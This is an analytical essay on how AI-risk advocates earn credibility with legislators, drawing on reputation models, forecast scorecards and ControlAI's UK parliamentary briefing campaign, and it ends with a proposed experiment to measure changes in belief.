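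Concern for her reputation can lead an adviser to lie even if she wants only good policy. Suppose she believes that AI-generated fraud is a real danger, but cares far more about AI-assisted bioweapons, on which she will advise the same legislator next year. He will act on a danger if he thinks it is at least 40% likely. If she warns him about fraud and is right, her later warning about bioweapons will raise his estimate of that danger to only 26%. If she tells him not to worry about fraud, the later warning will raise it to 50%, and he will act. She may therefore play down fraud so that he will believe her about bioweapons.

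If enough honest advisers did this, the legislator would learn less and less from a reassurance. Morris finds that when advisers care enough about their reputations, the only equilibrium is the babbling one, in which the listener ignores everything they say. But concern for reputation also makes biased advisers exaggerate less and helps the listener identify them, so its overall effect on him can be good or bad.

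Morris gives the example of a foreign policy analyst during the Cold War who favoured better relations with Cuba but didn't want to seem soft on communism. An aide in a sceptical senator's office who finds one AI warning convincing is in a similar position. He may keep that opinion to himself so that colleagues don't discount everything else he says about technology.

*Reputational cheap talk* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) looks at experts whose motives nobody questions but who want to seem accurate. Such experts usually have a reason not to be honest. In the paper's simplest case, an expert's evidence about whether a claim is true points the right way 80% of the time. She will report it honestly only if the listener starts out thinking the claim is between 20% and 80% likely to be true.

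Suppose everyone thinks a danger is 10% likely, and an advocate has evidence that should raise her estimate to 31%. No danger is still more likely, so if she wants to be right, she will predict that, and the legislator won't learn that the probability has roughly tripled.

He can reduce this problem by asking her for a probability and scoring it by a fixed rule. Forecasters often use the Brier score, which is the square of the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and an expert always gets her best expected score by stating the probability she believes. If she believes 31%, she expects a score of 0.21 if she says so, and 0.26 if she says 10% to fit in with everyone else.

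Ottaviani and Sørensen also describe cases in which experts who know how good they are exaggerate their views instead of shading them towards the common one, because better experts tend to hold more extreme beliefs. A bold AI forecast may therefore come from someone with strong evidence or from someone who wants to appear to have it.

### When nobody can check the main claim

Building a reputation this way requires the facts to come out while the legislator can still use them. If an advocate says that AI may cause a catastrophe, the legislator can't wait for the catastrophe to find out whether she was right. He has to judge her by her other claims, each of which should have a date, a probability and a clear test.

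On 30 September 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who risked his shares to speak freely, told a Senate subcommittee that AI companies might soon automate AI research. He put the chance at about 50% by the end of 2028 (Kokotajlo, 2026, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*). That is much more useful than "soon", because senators can check whether it has happened by then. But neither outcome would show that 50% was wrong, so they need to see many such forecasts to judge a forecaster's accuracy.

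Suppose a legislator can't tell whether an advocate is careful, so that the things she calls 80% likely happen 80% of the time, or an exaggerator, for whom they happen only half the time. He starts at even odds:

| What she called 80% likely | Happened | Chance that she is careful |
|---|---|---|
| 3 events | 2 | 51% |
| 10 events | 8 | 87% |

Legislators can learn almost nothing about an advocate's reliability from three predictions, but quite a lot from ten, if she published them all before the outcomes were known and they concern different things. If all ten are about test scores and depend on the next OpenAI model, they are closer to one prediction.

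Leaving out probabilities can cause trouble even for people who take forecasting seriously. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote a detailed story in which AI becomes superhuman during 2027. In November 2025 they added a note explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year, while their medians were somewhat later. If a forecaster gives 2027 a 20% chance and every other year less, 2027 is her most likely year, but she still thinks there is an 80% chance it will happen in some other year or not at all. A legislator who sees only the title will reasonably read it as a prediction that fails if AI isn't superhuman by the end of 2027.

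Public corrections are the other substitute. Kokotajlo's organisation, the AI Futures Project, graded its own forecasts in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) and reported that measurable progress in 2025 had reached only about 65% of the pace in its scenario. It also admitted that an error in a graph it had shared made the expected progress look faster. An alarmist would have wanted to hide both facts, so disclosing them builds credibility in the same way as the "no danger" report in the first example.

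One weakness is that the forecasters chose their own grading method. Averaging over categories gave them 65%, while averaging over individual predictions gave 75%. They published both figures and explained their choice, and in this case they emphasised the lower one, but an outside grader would still be more convincing. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) is an outside grading of a well-known 2024 essay that predicted human-level AI by 2027. It rates three of the essay's major predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong and four as open or too early to grade, and lists in advance what evidence would change each verdict.

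Kokotajlo's organisation, the AI Futures Project, also revises its timelines in public. They got longer during 2025. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for AI that can replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August the group's timelines had shortened slightly again, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

Forecasters should move their predicted dates when the evidence changes, even though a sceptic may take repeated changes as a sign of guessing. The sceptic should worry if a forecast always moves in the same direction. If an advocate puts the probability of an event at 20% today and expects next year's evidence to raise it to 30%, she should say 30% now. An honest forecaster's revisions should therefore be hard to predict, and over several years some should go in each direction.

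How much a legislator can learn from an advocate's correction also depends on its direction. *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026) reported that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as early as 2027. An expert who admits to having predicted too late a date is open about a mistake, but an alarmist could easily make the same admission. An advocate would find it harder to admit that AI is progressing more slowly than she warned.

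### How AI forecasts have turned out

Legislators who think that AI advocates exaggerate can now check part of that belief, because enough forecasts have come due.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people. Some were experts in areas such as AI and biosecurity, and the rest were superforecasters, who had excellent records in earlier forecasting tournaments. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 questions to come due. On four measures of AI progress, the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%. The same people overestimated progress in clean hydrogen and in machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air, so they weren't cautious about all new technology.

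Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scores forecasts from a survey that is closer to the argument in Congress, because most of its 421 participants were worried about AI. Three-quarters of them saw a more than 10% chance that machines able to do every human job would lead to something like extinction.

The table adds forecasts from later surveys by the Forecasting Research Institute and from *AI 2027*:

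| Forecast | Expected | Actual | AI moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold medal at the maths Olympiad by 2025 (superforecasters, 2022) | 2.3% chance | Happened in July 2025 | Faster |
| Score on very hard maths problems, end of 2025 (worried forecasters) | 40% | 40.7% | As expected |
| Score on hacking competition tasks, end of 2025 (same group) | 62% | 82% | Faster |
| Score on real programming problems, end of 2025 (same group) | 88% | 80.9% | Slower |
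| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 (same group) | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Faster |
| Measurable progress in 2025 (*AI 2027*) | 100% of its pace | About 65% | Slower |
| Score on competitive programming problems, end of 2030 (experts) | 33% | 33% soon after the survey closed | Faster |
| Longest task AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 (experts) | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 | Faster |

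Task length here means how long a task would take a skilled person. The figures come from Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), and the experts made that forecast between 20 April and 11 May. The competitive programming result comes from Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

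Most forecasters expected slower progress than occurred. In Epoch AI's survey, forecasters who were worried about AI predicted AI test results well but badly underestimated revenue. *AI 2027*, one of the most aggressive published scenarios, predicted faster progress than occurred. A legislator can therefore reject the general claim that people who worry about AI exaggerate how fast it is improving, while still expecting somewhat slower progress than the boldest scenarios predict.

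A forecast about mathematics is an even more striking case, but it is complicated to score. The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. Both groups gave this about a 20% chance by 2030. In September 2026 OpenAI released a solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, as Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. On 20 November an Anthropic mathematician working with Claude announced a proof of another, the Riemann hypothesis, and independent mathematicians checked it by computer the next day.

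The forecasters may have doubted that the prize would be awarded in time more than they doubted the AI. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains that the prize committee waits at least two years after a solution is published, and that it took seven years to recognise the only earlier one. Because of that rule, he put the chance at 2% for 2027, but he gave 40% for 2030. An advocate who wants credit for a prediction should say in advance who will decide whether it came true, and by what rule.

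Two of Epoch AI's forecasting results concern subjects that legislators care about directly. The forecasters gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons to "high" during 2025, and it did. Many had not expected models to give real help to people without much training. They also predicted that 2% of Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, but only about 0.6% did. The forecasters were better informed about policy than about politics, so a legislator who trusts an advocate's account of what models can do should still look elsewhere to learn what voters think.

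None of these scores shows who is right about catastrophe. In the 2022 tournament, people who were more accurate in the short run were neither more nor less worried about human extinction than those who were less accurate. Individual forecasters also failed to beat a simple formula that continued existing trends. An advocate who has predicted AI test scores well has given legislators reason to believe their predictions of next year's scores. That record helps support the first step of the argument for catastrophe, that AI will become very capable, but does little to support the step from capable AI to disaster.

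### What false alarms cost

Tornado warnings provide the best evidence of how false alarms affect later warnings, because the United States issues many of them and records each outcome. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared parts of the country with different false alarm rates. They found evidence that false alarms make the public less responsive, which people had long suspected but earlier research had done little to support. A tornado was more likely to kill people if it struck an area with a worse record of false alarms, as Simmons told The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*.

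Forecasters have since become slower to issue warnings. One told the newspaper that their skill had not changed but that they had adopted "a higher threshold for warning". As a result, they raise fewer false alarms but also miss more tornadoes and give people less time to take cover.

An AI safety group faces the same choice. The advocate in the first example warned about 90% of real dangers and 60% of unreal ones, so her warning raised a legislator's estimate from 10% to 14%. If she set a higher threshold and warned about 70% of real dangers and 20% of unreal ones, her warning would raise the estimate from 10% to 28%. A legislator who acts only when his estimate reaches 20% would then act on 70 of every 100 real dangers instead of none, although she would stay silent about the other 30.

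The comparison with tornadoes has limits. Sheltering takes a few minutes, so people can sensibly respond to warnings that are usually wrong, while an AI law may cost billions. Residents also know within the hour whether a tornado came. And everyone in a county gets warnings from the same weather service, whereas legislators hear from dozens of AI groups and may not remember which one said what. If legislators blame all of them for one group's false alarm, the careful groups lose credibility too, and the careless one has less reason to avoid another false alarm.

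### "They said the world would end before"

Sceptics often treat AI warnings as the latest in a long series of failed prophecies. R Street Institute's *Is AI doomsday another bust?* (2026) begins with a climate warning by Greta Thunberg and the belief that the Mayan calendar predicted the world would end on 21 December 2012. It then quotes the Anthropic researcher who put the chance of AI killing all humans at more than 10% within the next decade.

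In its *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum* (2023), the technology think tank ITIF recalled fears that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. It didn't, and ITIF argued that stopping the research would have been a mistake. ITIF also accepted that the absence of a catastrophe doesn't mean policymakers should ignore risks.

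Advocates usually reply, correctly, that a warning of a 10% risk isn't wrong just because nothing happens. Suppose a legislator thinks an advocate who puts the risk of disaster at 10% a decade and a sceptic who puts it at 1% are equally likely to be right. A decade without a disaster has a 90% chance if the advocate is right and a 99% chance if the sceptic is, so after one such decade the legislator should still give the advocate's view a 48% chance. Even seven such decades would only reduce that to about one-third. By contrast, a prediction that the world would certainly end on 21 December 2012 was clearly false by the next morning.

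But if ten quiet years can't count much against the 10% claim, they can't earn its author much credit either, and they wouldn't expose someone who had made the number up. Legislators are right to dislike a warning that fits every outcome they are likely to see. Advocates can respond by also making claims that could be proved wrong sooner. Jacob Coxon, whose resignation set off the debate of September 2026, said that by the end of 2027 "things could be out of control already". If he also said which events would count as out of control, and how likely he thought they were, Congress could judge his forecast in little more than a year.

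The history of failed prophecies gives a legislator a reason to start with a low estimate of the risk, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. Nobody would be left to record a correct prediction of human extinction, so the record could only contain failures. Warnings of smaller disasters have sometimes been right, as when scientists warned for years before 2020 that a pandemic was coming.

The collider case also differs from AI in who was worried. The laboratory that runs the collider still explains on its website why the fear of black holes is mistaken, whereas in 2026 some of the loudest warnings about AI came from people who build it. They may be wrong, or may gain from the alarm, but a legislator can't dismiss them as outsiders who don't understand the technology.

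### When the people who remember leave

Advocates build their reputations with particular legislators and aides, who eventually leave. House members face election every two years, and overworked aides often leave sooner. If one-third of the aides who know an advocate's record left each year, fewer than a third would remain after three years. Senator Tillis, who urged the president to look at what the AI companies had seen, did not run again in 2026, so anyone who spent years earning his trust must start again with his successor.

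Turnover hurts advocates who have proved honest and helps alarmists who have been exposed. In the first example, when a new legislator takes over, the honest advocate's credibility falls from 100% back to 50%, while the exposed alarmist's rises from zero to 50%. Sobel's adviser behaves well only if she expects to need the same listener again, so frequent elections weaken the reason to build trust and reward people who exploit it quickly.

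Advocates can protect their reputations by making sure they don't depend on one person's memory. Committee aides, the Congressional Research Service and the GAO serve many members, and some of their staff stay through several elections. In Britain, civil servants stay when the government changes, although they change posts often. A new office will still know nothing about the advocate, so she can bring it a dated list of all her predictions, with the failures marked, and the name of an aide from the other party who has checked it.

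## Access, public support and belief

An advocate who shows her track record to a legislative office that doesn't know her will usually get a polite hearing, but she may not learn whether anyone believed her. Advocacy groups report what they can count, such as meetings and signatures, but both numbers can rise without any legislator changing his mind about AI.

### Five outcomes

A campaign can win a meeting, an expression of interest, a signature, a bill or vote, or a changed belief. People often treat these as stages of one process, but any of them can happen without the others:

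| Outcome | How it can happen without a changed belief | How a belief can change without it |
|---|---|---|
| Meeting | The office sees anyone from the district | A colleague or a news story persuades the legislator |
| Expressed interest | Legislators are polite to visitors | He leaves worried and keeps it to himself |
| Signature | He agreed already, or signing costs him nothing | He believes more than before, but not enough to sign |
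| Bill or vote | He follows his party or expects to lose | The leadership never schedules a vote |

Several cases described earlier fit the table. A state legislator who clicked on a link about AI showed interest at most. Ted Cruz voted against his own moratorium on state AI laws once it was sure to fail, so his vote is not evidence of his view of AI. Legislators in one Southern chamber cosponsored more bills after somebody briefed their officemates, even though they had no meeting themselves.

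Signatures can even mislead a campaign about which legislators changed their minds most. Suppose legislators will sign a statement about AI only if they think a danger is at least 10% likely. A briefing raises one legislator's estimate from 9% to 11%, and he signs. It raises another's from 1% to 8%, which is still too low for him to sign. The campaign counts the first as a success and the second as a failure, although the second changed his mind far more.

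### What donors get

*Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (Kalla and Broockman, 2016) reports the best experiment on access. In the summer of 2013, CREDO Action, a liberal group with about 3.5 million members, was asking US representatives to cosponsor a bill to ban a chemical. In each of 191 districts, it found around a dozen of its members who had given money to political campaigns and were willing to meet with their representative's office. All 191 representatives belonged to one party, and none had yet cosponsored the bill.

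Kalla and Broockman sorted the offices into groups of three with similar ideology, seniority and environmental voting records. In each group, one randomly chosen office got an email asking for a meeting with "local campaign donors", and the other two got the same email with "local constituents" instead. The email did not say whose campaigns the donors had supported.

| Most senior person the office offered | Constituents (127 offices) | Donors (64 offices) | p-value |
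|---|---|---|---|
| Member of Congress | 2.4% | 7.8% | 0.07 |
| At least a chief of staff | 2.4% | 12.5% | 0.006 |
| At least a legislative director or deputy chief of staff | 5.5% | 18.8% | 0.005 |
| At least a legislative assistant or district director | 30.7% | 37.5% | 0.17 |
| Anyone | 43.3% | 48.4% | 0.26 |

Revealing that the visitors were donors made little difference to whether they got a meeting, but it made them much more likely to meet a senior official. Of the 64 offices that expected donors, 12 offered a senior official, compared with 7 of the 127 that expected ordinary constituents. This may explain why congressional staff in the survey described earlier said they were no more willing to meet donors than constituents, since donor status mainly affected how senior a person they met.

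Kalla and Broockman point out that an office might have taken the word "donors" as a sign that the group cared more about the bill. If so, the visitors got better access because the group seemed committed, not because the office hoped for money. Either way, a group whose members don't give to campaigns can't use the tactic.

The experiment also shows why access should be measured separately from results. Only nine representatives cosponsored the bill during the study, in the same proportion in both groups, and several of their offices had never answered the emails. Nine is too few to rule out an effect. But an AI safety group that counted only its meetings with senior officials would have thought the donor emails a great success, even though they made no visible difference to cosponsorship.

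### How ControlAI briefs British lawmakers

ControlAI, a non-profit that wants a ban on superintelligence, has published more about its meetings than most advocacy groups. Leticia García Martínez, one of its policy advisers, briefed over 70 British parliamentarians between late 2024 and mid-May 2025, and described the experience in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*. Just over a third were MPs, about as many sat in the House of Lords, and the rest came from the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

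She reached most of the parliamentarians through cold emails and persistent follow-up. Briefings lasted about 45 minutes. By her estimate, 80–85% of the parliamentarians were only somewhat familiar with AI, and hardly any had staff with time to study it. One staff member told her that ChatGPT was good only for chicken recipes, "and not even very good ones". Many parliamentarians were glad of the chance to ask basic questions.

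García Martínez's main advice is to begin by handing the parliamentarian the 2023 statement on extinction risk, letting him read the signatories' names, and explaining who Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are. An advocate who opens with "AI poses an extinction risk" has to prove it, and she thought that someone in her position lacked the standing to do so. If the parliamentarian objected that technology executives were hyping their products, she could point to the scientists who had nothing to sell and the employees who had risked their shares to speak.

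This approach is sensible because legislators tend to discount claims from an advocate they don't know, and it suited an audience that had mostly never seen the statement. But parliamentarians who sign because Hinton did add little independent support for the statement's claims. Their signatures mainly show colleagues that signing is politically safe.

García Martínez also noticed that a friendly reception proves little, because parliamentarians won't tell a visitor that she has wasted their time. She looked instead for actions, such as an introduction to a colleague or an offer to sponsor an event. One in three of the lawmakers she met publicly supported the campaign. Before the campaign began, people had told ControlAI that no lawmaker would sign anything so strongly worded.

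García Martínez's account is most useful for identifying beliefs that stop an argument from persuading legislators. One parliamentarian accepted that a company might develop a system with unacceptable risks, but assumed that its board would stop it. More evidence about dangerous models would not have changed his mind. García Martínez learned this by asking, and could not have learned it by counting meetings or signatures.

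### What signatories put their names to

ControlAI asks parliamentarians to sign a statement which notes that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads have called the risk of extinction a global priority. The statement says that specialised AI is beneficial but superintelligent AI "would compromise national and global security". It adds that the UK can manage the risks by "delivering on its promise" to introduce binding regulation of the most powerful systems.

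The first part is a summary of what other people have said, so a parliamentarian who thinks they are wrong could truthfully sign it. The second is a substantive claim about what superintelligence would do, but not about whether or when anyone will build it, so someone who thinks it is a century away can agree. The third is a call for the government to keep its word, which a backbencher of any party can comfortably support. Parliamentarians who sign could therefore assign almost any probability to an AI catastrophe.

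### The May 2026 evaluation

By 5 May 2026, ControlAI had 125 signatories, 93 of them at Westminster and 32 in the devolved legislatures. The figures come from an evaluation that lgonza and a co-author posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site. About three full-time staff had held more than 160 meetings, including one with the Prime Minister's office. About 48.5% of the politicians who did not support the campaign before their meeting went on to sign.

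That rate can't account for all the signatures. If each of 160 meetings was with one person who had not yet signed, a 48.5% rate would produce about 78 signatures. The other 47 or so people would have signed by email or before their meeting began, and the evaluation excludes them from the rate. It attributes only five to ten signatures to constituents' emails.

The success rate had also risen. About 23 of the first 70 lawmakers signed, or one in three, so the next 90 meetings would have to have produced about 55 signatures, a rate of roughly 60%. García Martínez and her colleagues may have improved their pitch. But signing is also safer once more colleagues have signed, some lawmakers briefed in 2025 may have signed a year later, and AI was in the news far more by 2026.

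lgonza and the co-author compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns, and concluded that its recruitment was at or near the top for speed and used fewer resources than any comparable campaign. They declare a conflict of interest. Both belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that works with ControlAI and that some ControlAI staff helped to found, and ControlAI had the chance to comment on a draft. They published the work openly so that others could criticise it.

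One criticism is that they count everyone who signed, whichever chamber they sit in. Two of the eight campaigns did not recruit parliamentarians at all: Greenpeace collected pledges from voters, and the Palestine Solidarity Campaign collected them from local councillors. A third, the anti-poverty charity Results UK, counts membership of parliamentary groups over 40 years. For the rest, the evaluation's own figures allow a comparison of MPs alone:

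| Campaign | MPs | Time | MPs per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask (climate law) | 412 | 3.5 years | 118 |
| People's Pledge (EU referendum) | 87 | 1 year | 87 |
| Zero Hour (climate and nature bill) | 192 | 5.5 years | 35 |
| ControlAI | About 46 | 16 months | 35 |
| Net Zero Scrutiny Group | About 50 | 3 years | 17 |
| Conservative Environment Network | 130 at its peak | 15 years | 9 |

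ControlAI recruited MPs at the same pace as Zero Hour, which had only one or two people working on Parliament, and more slowly than two of the others. Its lead over Zero Hour comes from members of the Lords, who are unelected, and members of the devolved legislatures, who have no vote at Westminster.

In ControlAI's defence, it had the hardest subject. Zero Hour began after Parliament had passed a climate law and declared a climate emergency, and the People's Pledge had the support of newspapers and 61% of the public. When ControlAI started, Ted Lieu was the only sitting legislator anywhere who had signed a statement on extinction from AI. The Big Ask had well over 100 staff, and its 412 names were on a parliamentary motion, which commits an MP to little. ControlAI's record is impressive for a team of three with no contacts, though it is not clearly the fastest of these campaigns.

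The evaluation also shows that ControlAI had little access to ministers. From late 2024 to the end of 2025, ministers held at least 530 meetings about AI with the industry and its supporters, and roughly one with ControlAI. Ministers decide most of what becomes law in Britain, so the support of a hundred backbenchers may matter less than a few meetings with ministers.

### What the signatures can't show

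Lawmakers who accept a meeting about AI risk are not typical. The 125 signatories were about 8.9% of all parliamentarians, so there are about 1,400 in total. Suppose that 200 of them would sign ControlAI's statement if anyone asked, and that 80 of those 200 accept a meeting because the subject already interests them. Another 80 of the remaining 1,200 also accept. If the briefings persuade nobody, 80 of the 160 will still sign, a success rate of 50%. ControlAI's rate of 48.5% could therefore arise whether the briefings were useless or worked well.

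ControlAI rightly excluded from that rate anyone who supported the campaign before the meeting, but it still can't tell which of the remaining supporters only needed to be asked. For that, it would need a similar group of lawmakers who got the request without the briefing.

The effects of events are just as hard to separate from those of the campaign. When the MP Melanie Ward spoke about superintelligence in June 2026, she cited Anthropic's Mythos model, which had found unknown flaws in every major operating system. A parliamentarian briefed that spring could have signed because of the briefing, because of Mythos, or because the briefing helped him understand what he had read about Mythos.

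None of this means the campaign failed. Most coalitions begin by asking people who already agree, and their public support can be worth having even if no beliefs have changed. But a donor who wants to fund persuasion can't tell from these figures how many minds the money would change.

### North America

ControlAI's results in other countries so far are mostly counts of the lawmakers and staff it has met. According to lgonza and their co-author, one employee in Canada met 100 lawmakers in about nine months. In the United States, with slightly more than one full-time employee, ControlAI briefed 18 members of Congress and the staff of more than 90 offices over a similar period. Meetings in the United States are usually with staff, as CREDO Action also found, so an adviser has to persuade a staffer who must then persuade the member.

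Advocates had such access by 2023, when one described holding 50 to 70 meetings with congressional staff. The account is dated, because the models, the incidents and the politics have changed since, but it shows that offices were willing to hear about AI risk long before Congress came close to acting on it.

In Canada, the meetings were followed by parliamentary hearings on superintelligence. Andrea Miotti (2026), who runs ControlAI, says the group's work led to them. He and a colleague testified, as did Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute and Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, two other organisations that campaign on AI risk. Getting a hearing with so many sympathetic witnesses is a real achievement, but it is still a form of access. A committee may hold a hearing because its members are convinced or because they want to decide whether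 they should be.

### From signatures to an amendment

Two debates in the House of Lords followed the British briefings. Then, on 18 March 2026, the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed an amendment to a cyber security bill. ControlAI says it worked with him on the amendment, which would have let ministers take the power to shut down data centres, or AI systems running in them, in an emergency that posed a "catastrophic risk". UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) lists 11 cosponsors: seven Labour MPs, two Conservatives, one from Plaid Cymru and one independent.

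Cosponsoring a specific amendment commits an MP to more than signing a general statement does, and far fewer MPs did it. Even if all 11 cosponsors had also signed ControlAI's statement, they would be about a quarter of the MPs who signed it.

The Commons debated the amendment on 16 June. Ward argued that government must be able to switch such systems off, and pointed to the amendment's safeguards, including a report to Parliament within seven days and a right of appeal to the High Court. The minister, Kanishka Narayan, said he shared the concern, but that the bill already let the government direct a regulated company on national security grounds. He said this could include making the company stop using an AI model and isolate it. Sobel asked for a meeting in response (Hansard, 2026).

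MPs did not vote on the amendment, so we don't know how many would have supported Sobel or whether the minister's answer satisfied them. Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) lists the three proposals that did go to a vote that day. The government defeated all three, and the bill then passed the Commons. The amendment had some value because it put superintelligence on the parliamentary record and drew a statement of the government's position, but it changed no law.

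The Liberal Democrat Tim Clement-Jones revived the idea in the Lords, proposing his own last-resort power to halt a runaway system, according to TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*. On 8 September Sobel used the Ten Minute Rule to introduce a bill to ban the development and use of superintelligence in the UK. The rule gives a backbencher a few minutes to make the case for a new law, but such bills seldom become law without the government's help.

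Three days later more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to back the bill, as Stan (2026) reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*. The letter is better evidence of conviction than the earlier statement, because it names a bill and its Labour signatories were asking their own leader to reverse his position. The government still said the bill was not the right approach. The letter came in the same week as Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, so the number of signatories can't be credited to briefings alone.

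By then Parliament was discussing the subject regularly. In October, Mansfield (2026) reported in *Ben Lake to call for restrictions on advanced AI in Commons debate* that Lake, the Plaid Cymru cosponsor of Sobel's amendment, would press for binding rules and an international agreement.

### The proposals in Congress

The American proposal closest to what ControlAI wants is a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced on 23 September 2026. It would permanently ban superintelligence and create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence' as tech CEOs urge U.N*). People who broke the ban could face up to 20 years in prison, which Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up* (2026) compares to the existing penalties for unlawfully developing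 nuclear weapons.

The other proposals, described in earlier sections, ask for less: a kill switch, federal testing, independent audits or a duty of care.

A bill shows what its sponsor is willing to say in public. Sanders had little prospect of passing his bill with Republicans in charge of both chambers, so it is poor evidence of what Congress as a whole believes and no evidence of what ControlAI's meetings with 18 members achieved. The talks among Cruz, Klobuchar and Thune on a duty of care are better evidence about sceptics, because Cruz took part despite distrusting the companies, though that doesn't prove he thought the danger was real.

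### An experiment that would measure belief

ControlAI could find out whether its briefings change minds, and it wouldn't need to brief anyone it wasn't going to brief already. CREDO Action's emails showed that a working campaign can include a randomised experiment without deceiving anybody. A version for AI briefings might run like this:

1. ControlAI invites lawmakers as usual until 200 have accepted.
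2. Each fills in a short private form, giving the probability of several dated events, such as an AI system shutting down a hospital network before 2029.
3. University researchers randomly give half of them a briefing in the next month and the other half one in three months' time.
4. All 200 fill in the form again after two months, when only the first half have had their briefing.
5. For a year, the researchers record what each lawmaker does in public.

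Everyone in both halves accepted the invitation, and news about AI reaches both, so neither self-selection nor the news can explain a difference between them. The result would apply only to lawmakers willing to take such a meeting, but those are the ones ControlAI can brief.

The researchers should also randomise the content. Half of the briefings could open with the list of famous signatories and half with test results from current models. This would check whether García Martínez's advice, which may have been right in 2025, still holds.

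Two hundred lawmakers is realistic, since ControlAI had briefed 279 across all countries by March 2026. If their answers have a standard deviation of about 20 percentage points, the difference between the two halves' average answers would have a standard error of 2.8 points, so the experiment would probably detect an effect of 8 points or more. Comparing each lawmaker's second answer with their first would make the experiment more sensitive.

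Lawmakers might give the answer they think their visitor wants. The university should therefore collect the forms and never show ControlAI an individual's answers. The form should also ask about a danger the briefing doesn't mention, such as a solar storm causing the electricity grid to fail. If the briefed lawmakers raise their estimate of that danger too, they have become more alarmed in general, or more eager to please, and have not necessarily learned about AI.

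Missing answers could be a bigger problem. Suppose half of those briefed think a danger is 2% likely and the other half 18%, and the briefing changes nobody's mind. If half of the sceptics don't return the second form, the average estimate rises from 10% to nearly 13%. The researchers would have to follow up with the people who didn't reply and report how many never did.

Campaigners want more than belief from lawmakers, so the researchers should also look for politically risky acts, such as cosponsoring an amendment the government opposes or voting against the party. These are rare. If 10% of the lawmakers who heard one version of the briefing took such a step within a year and 20% of those who heard the other did, a study of this size would detect the difference only about half the time. ControlAI could raise that chance by repeating the study in Canada and Germany and pooling the results.

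ControlAI should publish the plan before the first briefing and publish the results whatever they are. If half of the lawmakers still signed but the probabilities they gave privately had not changed, ControlAI would know that its briefings were finding existing supporters rather than persuading new ones, and that shorter meetings could achieve the same result.
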